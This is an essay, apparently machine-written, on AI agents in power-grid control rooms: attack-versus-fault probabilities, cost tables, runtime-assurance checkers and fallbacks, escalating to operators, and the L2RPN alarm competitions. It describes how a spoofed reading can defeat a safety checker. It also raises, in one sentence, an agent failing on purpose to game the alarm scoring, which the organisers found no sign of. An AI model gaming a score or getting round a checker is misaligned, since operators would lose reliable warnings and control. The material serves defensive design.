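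Published information also arrives late. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said on 3 November they had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly found software weaknesses. Three weeks later, the NCSC described an increase in attacks that had begun in September. NERC files its annual counts in March, so US figures for autumn 2026 will probably not appear until spring 2027.

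The fault rate varies as well. If a storm triples the number of faults while the number of attacks stays constant, the odds that a given fault is an attack fall to a third, and a flag from the detector means only about a 1.5% chance of an attack. The company should be reluctant to apply the whole reduction, since an attacker may choose bad weather as cover. Many failures are ordinary, even in an autumn with many warnings. Skinner notes that US officials attributed most of the recent outages at Microsoft and federal agencies to technical problems, although the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident.

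People should set the rate, record their reasons and choose a date when any change expires. The agent should not adjust the rate by itself after every headline, such as those that followed the Israeli outage.

### Three ways the calculation goes wrong

An agent can multiply likelihood ratios only if each new piece of evidence adds information that the earlier evidence did not contain. NERC reports that in 2024 a US grid company received 20 alerts about failed logins from two distant locations. All the attempts used the same username, so the company concluded that one attacker was probably responsible. If an agent gave each alert a likelihood ratio of 2 and multiplied all 20, it would get a ratio of more than a million from what was essentially one event.

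Detectors that share data cause the same problem. Suppose a second detector reads the same network traffic as the first, has the same error rates, and flags 95% of the attacks and 60% of the faults that the first one has flagged. Its flag then has a ratio of only about 1.6 and raises the chance of an attack from 4% to 7%. Treating the two flags as independent would raise it to 67%. The company can measure this overlap on past faults. Without that measurement, the agent should count only the stronger of the two flags.

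The agent can also count a warning twice. If the company has already raised the base rate because of the FBI's announcement, the agent must not treat the announcement as further evidence when an anomaly occurs.

The agent can also go wrong by accepting a detector's confidence score without adjusting for the base rate. Suppose a classifier trained on the Mississippi and Oak Ridge data, where 71% of the samples came from attacks, gives a 97% probability of attack. The odds are then about 32 to 1, but the odds of an attack in the training data were already about 2.4 to 1. Dividing 32 by 2.4 gives a likelihood ratio of about 13. With a true base rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability of an attack is about 1.3%.

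This correction assumes that the classifier's probabilities were accurate on its training data. It also assumes that real faults look like the laboratory ones, but they often don't. When a language model writes "I am 90% sure", that figure may be unreliable too. The company should treat it as a score rather than a probability, and check how often the model has been right when it gave that score.

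Likelihood ratios are based on past attacks, but a new attacker may choose what the agent sees. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 100 and the detector raises no alarm. If the detector catches 90% of attacks, the lack of an alarm lowers the chance of an attack to about 1 in 1,000. If this attacker knows how to avoid the detector, and the chance of catching them is only 20%, the chance of an attack is still about 1 in 120, close to the base rate.

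An attacker can also plant evidence, either to make an attack look harmless or to make the company overreact to a fault. The FBI warns that attackers can falsify the labels software uses to identify itself on a network. The agent should therefore record whether an intruder could have created or removed each piece of evidence. A neighbouring company's meter reading or a technician's answer by telephone can keep its full weight if the intruder could not have influenced it. The company can limit how much a reassuring log entry on the suspect device lowers the odds of an attack, for example to no less than half their previous value.

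### Checking calibration when attacks are rare

An agent is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. When it gives a 4% chance of attack, about 4% of those cases should turn out to be attacks. Weather forecasters can check this quickly because it rains often, but a grid company may wait years for one confirmed attack.

The illustrative detector flags about 2% of anomalies. A company that investigates 1,000 anomalies a year would need almost five years to collect 100 flagged cases, and would expect about four of them to be attacks. The actual number could easily be one or eight by chance, so even five years of records would be a weak test of that estimate.

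Checking the parts separately is more practical. Faults are plentiful, so the company can measure the detector's false-alarm rate directly. If the detector flagged 100 of 5,000 confirmed faults, the rate is 2%, with a margin of about 0.4 percentage points. To measure the detection rate, the company needs to stage attacks on a test system. If the detector caught 45 of 50, the true rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 79% and 96%. Real attackers may behave differently from the testers, so the detection rate for real attacks is more uncertain than that range suggests.

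The company can then combine the two sets of results, but it must weight them to match the realistic proportions of attacks and faults. A test set that is half attacks and half faults will make almost any detector look better than it would in practice. Giving each fault in that set 999 times the weight of each attack reproduces a base rate of 1 attack in 1,000 events.

Accuracy is useless for scoring these estimates, because an agent that always answered "fault" would be right 999 times out of 1,000 and miss every attack. A logarithmic score works better. Its penalty for each case is −ln(p), where p is the probability the agent gave to what actually happened. When the event is an attack, the penalty is 4.6 if the agent gave an attack a probability of 1%, 0.7 if it gave 50%, and infinite if it gave zero. The agent's average penalty should be lower than that of a rule that always states the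 base rate of attacks.

The agent can also practice by estimating the chance of more common events, such as a reading being false or a technician finding a worn sensor. The company will learn the outcomes of hundreds of these a year. Good results do not prove that the agent can estimate the chance of an attack, but if it is overconfident about worn sensors, its estimates for attacks deserve little trust.

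The answers also have to come from a fair sample. If the security team investigates only flagged cases, it will miss the attacks that the agent rated as improbable. The team should pick some apparently ordinary faults at random and examine them just as thoroughly. It should keep unresolved cases in the record and calculate the agent's score twice, once counting them as faults and once as attacks.

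### Why a range is safer than one figure

Suppose the company thinks the base rate lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and that the unexplained change to the meter has a likelihood ratio between 5 and 20. Given the detector's flag and that change, the chance of an attack could be from 18% to 90%. Reporting only 47% would hide how much the answer depends on assumptions nobody has been able to test.

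The agent should give the operator the range, the assumptions behind each end and the check most likely to narrow it. In this case, that check might be a phone call to the technician who last worked on the meter, who might be able to explain the change. The range covers only the uncertainty that people have entered, so the true value can still lie outside it, particularly if the attacker has done something new.

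A wide range for the probability of an attack can still be enough to act on. If the same action is acceptable at 18% and at 90%, the operator doesn't have to wait for a better estimate.

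## Choosing a safe action before the cause is known

When a reading is high and nobody knows why, the operator can compare the effects of each available action under every plausible cause. The goal is a conservative action, meaning one that staff can undo and whose worst result is tolerable under all of those causes. A small redispatch often meets both conditions, while opening a line or disconnecting customers may not.

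Doing nothing carries risk, because demand and weather keep changing while the operator waits, and a line with too much current keeps heating up. In *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems*, Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski (2018) simulated an extreme case in which the grid of western North America loses all communications at about four in the morning, when demand is lowest. By late afternoon demand has nearly doubled, and each power plant has been adjusting its output only to hold the frequency steady. Total supply still matches demand, but nobody controls which plants provide it, so the power flows drift away from the schedule that engineers had checked.

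Guttromson and his co-authors tried 1,000 random combinations in which each plant produced within 15% of its normal peak output. In about 13% of them, the power-flow calculation found no solution, which suggests strained voltages but doesn't prove a collapse. In some others, the flow between Oregon and California rose so far that relays would have disconnected the lines. The model was simplified, and they treat the result as an indication of what could happen. They also think that a stable grid would not become unstable merely because communications failed. Waiting a few minutes is therefore usually harmless on a stable grid, but much less likely to be harmless when a line may already be over its limit.

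### One reading, three causes and four actions

Suppose a line appears to be carrying 118% of its limit. If the reading is correct, the line will disconnect in 15 minutes. After the first checks, the agent estimates a 25% chance of a real overload, a 70% chance of a failed sensor and a 5% chance of a spoofed reading. Real overloads include any that an intruder caused by opening a breaker elsewhere.

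The table gives an invented cost for each action under each cause. The units are arbitrary and combine money, damage and harm to customers.

| Action | Real overload (25%) | Failed sensor (70%) | Spoofed reading (5%) | Expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 980 |
| Modest redispatch | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20.5 | 30 |
| Disconnect customers | 100 | 100 | 150 | 102.5 | 150 |
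| Open the line | 200 | 150 | 400 | 175 | 400 |

Waiting does no harm if the reading is false, but if it is true, the line disconnects and may start a cascade. The other three actions do more harm if the reading was spoofed than if the sensor failed, because the attacker may have wanted that response. Opening a healthy line is especially dangerous during an attack on the grid.

An action's expected cost is the average of its costs under each possible cause, weighted by the probability of that cause. For redispatch it is 0.25 × 20 + 0.70 × 20 + 0.05 × 30, or 20.5. Regret is the difference between what an action costs and what the best action for that cause would have cost. If the overload is real, waiting costs 1,000 and redispatch costs 20, so the regret from waiting is 980. An action's largest regret across the possible causes does not depend on their probabilities, which makes it useful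 when nobody has much confidence in them.

Redispatch is better on both measures. Waiting has a lower expected cost only if the chance of a real overload is below about 2%. The chance of an attack makes little difference. If a spoofed reading were 50% likely and a failed sensor only 25%, redispatch would cost 25 on average and waiting would still cost 250. The costs are also uncertain, but with the original probabilities, waiting has a higher expected cost unless the consequences of a real overload cost less than 82, about a twelfth of the figure in the table.

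The operator could first spend ten minutes on a phone call and redispatch only if the overload proves real. This would cost 5 on average if the call always gave the right answer in time. But a redispatch that comes too late costs 1,000, so redispatching immediately and making the call in the meantime is cheaper once the chance of missing the deadline exceeds about 6%.

Redispatch can also provide some evidence about the cause. If redispatch should lower the flow by 9 megawatts but the reading does not change, the value may have frozen, or someone may be replacing it. A reading that falls by 9 megawatts is less informative, because a sensor that always reads 30 megawatts too high would show the same fall.

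A redispatch is only conservative if the rest of the grid can absorb it. For example, a neighbouring line with a limit of 100 megawatts can take an extra 18 from the redispatch if it is already carrying 70, but not if it is carrying 90. The agent should run this check twice, once assuming the suspect reading is true and once assuming it is false. It should check voltages as well as flows, because in Spain the agreed steps for calming the power swings helped to raise the voltage.

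*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) reports that operators usually judge risks like these without risk-assessment software. An agent could fill in such a table within seconds, provided people had agreed beforehand on numbers for how bad each outcome would be. Cassiadoro and colleagues want any such tool to show which factors it used and how it combined them. An operator could then see that the answer depends on the 1,000 for a lost line and decide whether that figure makes sense today.

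### When every action is bad

Now suppose the same reading appears on a hot evening when nearly every power plant is at full output. The only plant that could relieve the line would send its power over another heavily loaded line. The customers whom the operator could disconnect include a hospital. The probabilities are the same, but the costs are different:

| Action | Real overload | Failed sensor | Spoofed reading | Expected cost | Largest regret |
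|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 750 |
| Redispatch | 400 | 300 | 500 | 335 | 500 |
| Disconnect customers | 250 | 250 | 400 | 257.5 | 400 |
| Open the line | 600 | 500 | 900 | 545 | 900 |

Waiting has the lowest expected loss if the chance of a real overload is 25%, but at 26% disconnecting customers would have a lower one, and nobody can estimate the chance that precisely. Disconnecting customers has the smallest regret, but it is not a conservative action when a hospital may lose power because of a broken sensor.

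Here the phone call is worth far more than any of the four actions. If the neighbouring control room can establish within ten minutes whether the reading is true, the operator can disconnect customers only if the line needs it. The expected cost then falls to 62.5 (25% of 250). The operator should call first and have the disconnection ready to complete in less than the remaining five minutes.

If nobody answers, the operator has to choose between two options with almost the same expected cost. A reasonable tie-breaker is to pick the option with the less severe worst outcome, which is disconnecting customers. That costs at most 400, while waiting could cost 1,000 and black out a region. But a company that adopted this rule would disconnect people needlessly in three out of four such cases, which is a strong argument for installing a second meter before next summer. The company should decide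 on the rule and who may give the order in advance, because 15 minutes is too short to debate them.

### Conservative operations

Situations like the hot evening usually develop over hours, and operators can often avoid them by widening the grid's safety margins early. North American grid companies call this "conservative operations". PJM's emergency manual, revised in June (PJM, 2026), lists storms, fires, fuel problems and attacks among the possible triggers. It also lists an "unknown operating state" and outages with unknown causes, so operators can act before they know whether the problem is a fault or an attack.

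The main change is to the limits. Under the N-1 rule, three identical parallel lines rated for 100 megawatts each may carry 200 between them, because the two that survive a failure can carry 100 each. If the operator wants the grid to survive the loss of any two, the total has to fall to 100. If the lines are carrying 180, that means moving 80 megawatts elsewhere. Protecting against every pair of failures would be very expensive, so PJM applies this stricter test to selected pairs. It may also do the following:

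- reduce transfers of power into, out of or across its area;
- pay for more reserve, meaning plants that can raise their output quickly;
- cancel maintenance that is not critical and bring equipment back into service;
- freeze changes to its software, data and computers.

The freeze keeps the computers stable and leaves technical staff free for urgent work. It also makes a strange reading easier to investigate, because a recent update is unlikely to be the cause. A company with a grid-control agent should extend the freeze to the agent's model, instructions and permissions.

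A simulation by Guttromson and colleagues shows how large such a margin might be. On the lines between Oregon and California, an automatic scheme prevents excessive flows after certain failures. When plants in Arizona suddenly stop supplying 1,400 megawatts, for example, it disconnects 1,000 megawatts of generation on the Columbia River. The scheme needs communications between distant sites. If the operators knew it was out of action, they would lower the flow on those lines by 300 to 400 megawatts in advance, whether a broken cable or an intruder had disabled it.

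Companies can also agree on what to do when their data conflict. Law Insider's *Conservative Operations Clause Samples* reproduces a contract clause from 2011 for cases where one company sees an overload and the other does not. Both must operate to "the most conservative result" until they can explain the difference. This works well for overloads because the higher reading is nearly always the safer one to believe. The rule is harder to apply to voltage, which can be too high or too low. If one company sees high voltage and the other sees low, correcting either could make the other problem worse, so the companies need a third measurement before making any large change.

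Conservative operations cost money, and repeatedly postponing maintenance leads to more faults later. So when a company introduces the stricter limits, it should also set a time to review them. US terrorism alerts work this way. Each has an end date, which the government can extend if it receives new information.

### Working without SCADA or the control-room software

Widening the margins assumes that the operator can still see the grid. Sometimes the data from one company become so poor that state estimation fails or gives doubtful results over a wide area. For cases where a cyber event at a member company is responsible, PJM prescribes roughly this sequence:

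1. The dispatcher checks whether the software's results are accurate.
2. The dispatcher looks for wrong inputs, such as a breaker in the wrong position on the screen, and corrects them by hand.
3. The dispatcher alerts technical support and the incident response team.
4. If appropriate, the dispatcher switches to another data source or to alternative control-room software.
5. If the data are still bad, PJM disables the member's data link and substitutes values from the last state estimate that it has verified as accurate.

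The last estimate before the problem became obvious may already contain false values, so it needs to be verified. Substituted values also go out of date. If demand in the member's area is growing by 20 megawatts an hour, a figure from three hours ago is 60 megawatts too low. An agent needs to know which values are substitutes and how old they are. Otherwise it may treat agreement among them as evidence that the grid is healthy, even though they are not new measurements.

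Losing the control-room software altogether is more serious. PJM's dispatchers then switch to a manual dispatch procedure, increase reserves and put an extra dispatcher on each shift. They consider sending staff to selected substations and power plants, and they may tell plants what range to stay within if communications fail completely.

The North American Transmission Forum (NATF), an association of grid companies, studied what operators would need if all such software failed across several regions for several days. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017) ranks eleven capabilities by priority, based on a small survey of the industry. Voice communication with other organisations comes first, followed by voice communication within the company, calculating the imbalance between supply and demand, and measuring frequency. Sending people to read instruments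 ranks seventh, just ahead of state estimation.

At least half of the companies that answered had more than one backup for each of the top four capabilities. But NATF warns that manual operation is less efficient and less reliable, and that companies cannot keep it up indefinitely. It also occupies people who would otherwise be repairing the computers.

Operators must also keep checking whether the grid could survive its next failure. NERC guidance (2017) describes ways to do this when the usual analysis software is unavailable. An agent could help by running power-flow calculations on a saved model, using readings that staff collect by telephone. It should not send commands while it lacks live measurements, because it could not see their effects.

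### A separate checker and a fallback

Margins and manual procedures help when people know that something is wrong, but an agent can also propose a dangerous action when everything looks normal. Engineers guard against this with runtime assurance, in which a simple, separate program checks a complex controller's commands while the system runs and switches to a trusted controller when necessary. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. The Boeing 777 uses the same principle, with a secondary flight controller based on the older 747's.

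On a grid, the process could work like this:

1. The agent proposes a command, such as moving 10 megawatts of output from one plant to another.
2. The checker calculates the resulting flows and voltages, then repeats the calculation for the loss of each major element.
3. The checker works out whether the fallback could still bring the grid back within its limits if the agent failed immediately after the command.
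4. If the command passes, the checker sends it to SCADA. If it fails, the checker rejects it and records why.
5. If the agent keeps proposing unsafe commands, or if the grid approaches a limit without any new command, the checker transfers control to the fallback.

The checker has to switch to the fallback early enough for it to work. Suppose a line has a limit of 100 megawatts, its flow can rise by 3 megawatts a minute, and the fallback needs two minutes to start lowering it. The flow can rise by 6 megawatts after the switch, so the checker must switch when the flow reaches 94 megawatts. If the meter can be off by up to 2 megawatts, the checker must switch when the reading reaches 92.

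Now suppose someone has spoofed the reading to be 10 megawatts too low. When the reading reaches 92, the true flow is already 102, and it may reach 108 before the fallback takes effect. The checker follows its rules but still switches too late. Grid-Agent's validator has the same weakness. Writing the checker in a different programming language, or buying it from a different supplier, would not help if it still read the same false value.

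The checker needs some data that reach it by another route. It could compare the meter with the one at the far end of the line and use the higher value. In the example, the far-end meter would have shown the true flow, and the checker would have switched to the fallback in time. Someone who can falsify either meter could then trigger a switch by making its reading too high. That is acceptable only if the fallback can run a healthy grid without doing damage.

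The fallback should also rely on as little of the suspect data as possible. Some of the grid's oldest controls need no communications. Many generators have a governor, which automatically raises their output when the frequency falls. If the frequency keeps falling, relays at North American substations start disconnecting customers, typically at 59.1 hertz. According to Guttromson and colleagues, these relays can cut up to a quarter of demand by the time the frequency reaches 58.3 hertz. Each relay measures the frequency itself, so a false value in the control room cannot affect it.

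These local controls are crude. A relay that disconnects a circuit also cuts power to any hospital on it. Governors balance supply and demand but do not respond to the load on each line, which is why the flows drifted in the simulation. Guttromson and colleagues therefore propose that grid companies continuously publish emergency schedules for power plants to follow if communications fail. These schedules would keep flows well below the lines' limits and would not rely on automatic schemes that need remote signals. A company could prepare a similar fallback for its agent by keeping a recent, fully checked schedule where the agent cannot change it.

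### Isolating a suspect component and steering without it

Sometimes the evidence points to one device or one agent, and the rest of the system can keep running without it. In *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints*, Frost and Nieße (2026) tested this case on a simulated neighbourhood grid. Separate agents managed wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and households, and together tried to use as much of the neighbourhood's own electricity as possible while responding to redispatch requests from the grid company.

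In Frost and Nieße's simulation, one compromised agent began sending the others false power values at step 20, and a controller responded at step 36 by excluding it. Frost and Nieße compared a central controller, which told every agent directly, with a decentralised one, in which agents passed the warning from neighbour to neighbour.

| Measure | During the attack | After central exclusion | After decentralised exclusion |
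|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the agents' solution | Outside the normal range | Back within it | Back within it |
| Time to reach a solution | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Number of messages | Normal | Normal | Occasional peaks above normal |

The agents kept finding solutions at their normal speed throughout the attack, and only the quality of the solutions fell. A supervisor watching only speed and message traffic would have missed the problem. In their earlier work on detection, Frost and Nieße also found that no arrangement could reliably spot false values without reading the messages' contents.

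Excluding an agent leaves its equipment uncontrolled. A central controller can assign the equipment to another agent, for example by passing on the information needed to run a set of solar panels, but a decentralised controller may lack the necessary information about its neighbours. On a transmission grid, the company would have to decide beforehand who takes over each plant or battery, since a battery whose agent has been excluded could cause an overload if it keeps charging.

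The experiment covered normal operation, the attack and the response to a correctly identified culprit, but not the mistaken exclusion of a healthy agent. Warnings between neighbouring agents would need particular care, because a compromised agent could accuse a healthy one. A company can reduce this risk by requiring a second source before it acts on an accusation.

Other researchers want the controller to recognise false measurements and keep operating the grid safely. PNNL has built a prototype called PowerDrone for automatic frequency control. Today, such control uses SCADA measurements that arrive every two to five seconds. PowerDrone uses much faster measurements and learns by trial and error in simulation. One module stages attacks, another detects them and chooses a response, and a third simulates the grid and its communications. The response can change the computer network as well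 as the output of power plants.

This approach could suit disturbances that are too fast for human approval. But PowerDrone has the same limits as other agents trained in simulation, so it would also need a separate checker and a fallback. A sensible first use would be proposing which measurements to ignore while conventional frequency control keeps running.

### When an attacker can predict the caution

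If an agent always responds to doubtful readings in the same way, an attacker could provoke that response on purpose. In the first table, redispatch after a spoofed reading costs 30. An attacker who triggered it 34 times would cause 1,020 in costs, slightly more than the cost of losing the line that redispatch was meant to protect. Repeated redispatch could also use up reserves or push power towards a part of the grid that the attacker wants to overload.

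The total band on the agent's redispatch limits this damage, but the company also needs a limit for each source of data. For example, the agent could be allowed to redispatch twice a day based on one meter's readings. After that, it would need confirmation from a source whose data arrives by a different route before acting on that meter again.

The agent must not stop responding to overloads when it reaches such a limit. Otherwise an attacker could use up the allowance with false alarms and then cause a real overload, which the agent would ignore. An agent that uses Bayes' rule can make the same mistake, because after several false alarms its estimated chance of a real overload may fall below 2%, the point at which waiting becomes the better choice. When the allowance runs out, the agent should hold the line at its last reduced flow, if the neighbouring lines can carry the diverted power,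 and pass the decision to the operator, who can send someone to inspect the meter. Holding one redispatch for an afternoon usually does less harm than making and reversing a dozen.

An attacker may also hope the company will isolate its own equipment. Suppose cutting off a substation's communications causes a loss of 60, because the control room no longer gets readings and staff have to drive there. If there is an intruder, cutting the link prevents a loss of 400. Isolation is then worthwhile only if the chance of an intrusion is above 15%. It is not worthwhile at the 5% chance in the first example, but it is for the meter in the previous section, where the chance was between 18% and 90%.

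A milder measure may be justified at a much lower probability of attack. Blocking remote commands to the substation while still receiving its readings might cause losses of 8 and prevent losses of 300, so it is worth doing if the probability of an attack is above about 3%. Before taking either measure, the operator and the security team need to check which automatic protection schemes use the link. If a scheme will stop working, the operator should first reduce the power flows that depend on it.

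Keeping the details of the agent's responses confidential is better than making the responses partly random, which some people would do so that an attacker could not plan around them. Randomness would make the agent harder to supervise, because operators could no longer tell an intended variation from a malfunction. PJM publishes its general rules but stops posting its emergency actions on its website during serious physical threats and during cyber events that disable its control-room systems. Secrecy is only a partial defence, because an intruder who has spent months in the network may have read the thresholds. The limits on repeated actions should therefore keep the damage tolerable even if an attacker knows exactly what they are.

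## Handing the decision to a human operator

An agent that has used up its redispatch allowance, or can find only bad actions, has to escalate, which means passing the decision to a person along with the information needed to make it. Escalating is risky because it takes minutes that the grid may not have. The person may also be busy, fail to answer the phone, or be looking at the same false reading as the agent.

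### When to escalate, and to whom

The company can write down the triggers in advance. A transmission company could reasonably have its agent escalate when:

- the grid needs an action outside the agent's authority;
- readings conflict, and the right physical action depends on which of them is true;
- the agent can find no action that would keep the grid within its limits if one more line failed;
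- the chance of an attack has risen far enough to justify a containment measure, such as blocking remote commands to a substation;
- the agent's own account or recent commands may have caused the anomaly.

Other anomalies can go into a log that the operators and the security team read once a shift. A reading that jumped for a minute, contradicted three others and went back to normal belongs there the first time it happens. If the same meter produces another such reading the next day, somebody should look at it.

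An agent that waits until it is confident will often escalate too late for the operator to solve the problem, so it has to work backwards from the deadline to find the latest moment it can escalate. Suppose a line's reading jumps at 14:05, and the line will disconnect at 14:20 if the reading is correct. A redispatch takes five minutes to take effect, and the operator needs about eight minutes to read the message, make a phone call and decide. The agent must then escalate by 14:07, even if its own checks would take until 14:15.

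| What the agent has found | Who decides | What they can add |
|---|---|---|
| A line near its limit, or conflicting readings | The operator | Authority over the grid, and a call to the site |
| A command or login that nobody can explain | The security team, with the operator informed | Account records and related alerts |
| A doubtful reading on a line shared with a neighbour | The operator, after calling the neighbouring control room | A reading from separate equipment |
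| A sign that the agent itself is at fault | The operator, who can suspend it | Records that the agent cannot alter |

The agent should tell the operator about every risk that the grid will exceed its physical limits, even when an attack looks likely, because the security team can't judge how much a line can carry. The operator, not the agent, should call the neighbouring company, unless both companies have agreed on a way to authenticate automated warnings. Legal notices to authorities have their own deadlines and should not delay these warnings.

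### A message the operator can use

Kelly (2024), in *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3*, divides an operator's thinking into making sense of a problem, deciding what to do and carrying it out. Too much data mainly harms the first of these, because operators struggle to work out what has happened and why. A message that only says "Line 12 overloaded" leaves all of that work to the operator. This one does some of it:

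> At 14:07, Line 12 reads 118% of its limit, but this is doubtful because the far-end meter reads 97%. Possible causes are a failed sensor (55–80%), a real overload (15–35%) or a falsified reading (2–10%). The agent has moved 10 MW off the line, which is the most it is allowed to move. If the 118% reading is true, the line will disconnect at 14:20. You have until 14:15 to decide whether to move another 30 MW or wait. The agent recommends first calling the neighbouring control room on the desk phone to ask for its own reading. If you don't answer, the agent will make no further changes.

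The message states the doubt straight after the reading, so the operator learns that another meter disagrees before acting on the 118% figure. It has no headline such as "Probable sensor failure" because, although that would be accurate here, it would encourage the operator to stop considering the other two causes, as happened at the Saudi refinery. The message also gives the deadline for a useful decision, five minutes before the line disconnects.

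The agent deliberately offers two actions instead of one. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues favour tools that give evidence for and against several options over tools whose advice the operator can only accept or reject. They expect this to reduce both blind acceptance and blind refusal. With eight minutes available, an operator can probably compare two or three options at most.

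### When the usual channel may be compromised

The control-room screen is the natural place for the agent's message to the operator, but it runs on the network that an intruder may have entered. Someone who can alter readings there may also be able to delete the message or change a figure in it. Once the agent suspects that network, it needs a separate way to alert the operator. A lamp and buzzer with their own wiring can't explain the problem, but operators can treat them as a signal to distrust the screen and open a printed procedure.

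People can then talk by telephone, radio or satellite phone, the kind of contact that NATF's survey ranked first. Attackers can disrupt telephones too. During the 2015 attack in Ukraine, bogus calls flooded at least one company's call centre. AI can now imitate a familiar voice, so anyone who receives an unexpected instruction should ring back on a known number.

A blocked message is harder to notice than a forged one, as the silent alarms in Ohio showed. The agent can make a blockage noticeable by sending a signal every minute to a separate device, which sounds an alarm when the signals stop. The device has to check that each signal is new and authentic, because an attacker could otherwise keep it quiet by replaying old signals.

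### When nobody answers

In the example, the agent could call the operator's desk at 14:07, a second desk at 14:09, and the shift supervisor and backup control centre at 14:11. The calls should continue until a named person gives a decision or takes over. Pressing "acknowledge" should not stop them, because operators press it to silence the noise during a flood of alarms, so it shows only that someone was near the desk.

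The agent must never gain authority because the operator hasn't answered, or an intruder could expand its powers by blocking the telephone. While it waits, the agent may take only actions the company has already approved. If there is no answer by 14:15, the company's preset rule applies, which for most lines means leaving the decision to the relay.

When an operator takes over, the agent has to stop sending commands for that part of the grid. Otherwise the operator and the agent may both try to correct the same overload and together push too much power onto a neighboring line.

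### The 2021 competition and its attention budget

All of this assumes that an agent can tell when it needs help. Researchers tested that ability in the 2021 edition of the "Learning to run a power network" competition, which attracted 100 participants. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning to run a power network with trust* that they expected operators to stay in charge for the foreseeable future and wanted agents that would warn the operators before failing.

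Each agent ran a simulated grid of 36 substations through 24 week-long test scenarios in five-minute steps. It could switch lines, rearrange connections inside substations and change the output of power plants. Lines that stayed overloaded too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnected automatically. A program called the opponent also disconnected one line at a time, about once a day, for two to eight hours. The agent failed a scenario as soon as any customers lost supply.

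The agent could raise an alarm and name one of three areas of the grid. To stop it from raising alarms constantly, Marot and colleagues gave the imaginary operator an attention budget. Each alarm reduced the budget by 1, and the budget recovered by 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent that sent three alarms in quick succession then had to wait about 16 hours to send another.

The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before a failure, which would give an operator time to study the problem. An alarm in the last 10 minutes came too late to count, and one more than an hour ahead was too vague. For an alarm sent t minutes before the failure, Marot and colleagues give the score as

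100 × (1 − |35 − t|/25) × F

where F is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. The scores they published fit a slightly more generous version, in which the fraction is squared. A failure without a valid alarm scored −200, and a scenario without a failure scored 100, so avoiding the failure was always at least as good as predicting it. Alarms made up 30% of the total score, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest.

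| | Winner (xd_silly) | Runner-up (SupremaciaChina) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios survived | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |
| Total score | 57.5 | 47.6 |

The two agents kept the grid running through the same number of weeks, and the winner's advantage came largely from its alarms. It looked up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve the overload. The runner-up searched for the best single action and reacted quickly to any overload, so it used up its alarm budget more often. In one January scenario, it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the grid collapsed. With no budget left, it then made a long series of changes without any apparent plan.

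Together, the two agents had seven failures without a valid warning. In six of those, the agent raised an alarm only ten minutes before the collapse, often just after the opponent had disconnected a high-voltage line. An operator could have acted on the alarm, but probably couldn't have done the careful study that Marot and colleagues had in mind.

The published scores imply that only one of the nine valid warnings named the right area. Some warnings were well timed only by luck, because the agent happened to use up its alarm budget at about the right moment. The winner's average rate implies that it raised some 80 alarms over about 132 simulated days, and it announced five failures in time. Many of the other alarms probably marked real difficulties that the agent went on to solve, but an operator who saw 15 alarms pass without harm might not hurry to respond to the next one.

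A scoring rule like this could give an agent an incentive to fail on purpose at the moment it had predicted. Marot and colleagues checked the failed scenarios and found no sign of this.

### Why a simple alarm suits a passive agent

Marot and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that is more informative about how to design an alarm. They gave two agents the same simple rule, which was to raise an alarm if one line is out of service and another is overloaded. The passive agent never changed anything on the grid, while the active agent simulated many possible actions to find one that would help. Neither agent survived to the end of any of the 24 scenarios, so each had 24 failures to warn about.

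| Alarm rule | Passive agent | Active agent |
|---|---|---|
| A line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| The same, plus a forecast of the next line loss | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

With a passive agent, an overload on a weakened grid nearly always ends in failure because nobody acts on it. A simple rule based on the state of the grid is therefore enough to predict the outcome. An active agent resolves many overloads, so the same rule uses up the alarm budget on problems the agent is about to fix. The remaining failures are complicated or sudden, and a simple rule is least likely to catch those.

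The improved rule simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack and raised an alarm if the loss would cause a serious overload. This helped the passive agent a great deal because it gave earlier notice of the same predictable failures. It helped the active agent less because the forecast still left out what the agent would do next.

A company therefore can't attach its existing overload alarm to a capable agent and expect useful escalation, because an alarm for an agent has to predict which situations the agent can't handle. As agents improve, they will need fewer alarms, but the remaining failures will tend to be harder to foresee, both for the agent and for the operator who takes over.

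### The 2023 edition and later work

In 2023 the organisers, who included the French transmission company RTE, stopped asking agents to predict when they would fail and instead asked them to identify the lines they could not do without in the coming hour. The grid was also larger, with 118 substations and 186 lines.

*Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, part of RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, shows how the simulator scores such an alert after the opponent has disconnected a line. These are its default values, which the competition may have adjusted:

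| | The agent copes for an hour | The grid fails within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alert sent beforehand | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

If p is the chance that the grid fails after losing the line, an alert scores 3p − 1 on average and silence scores 1 − 11p. The alert is better when p exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. An agent that followed this rule exactly would send many alerts that turn out to be unnecessary, since at the threshold the grid would cope six times out of seven. That is sensible if the operator only has to glance at a list, but much less so if each alert means a phone call at three in the morning.

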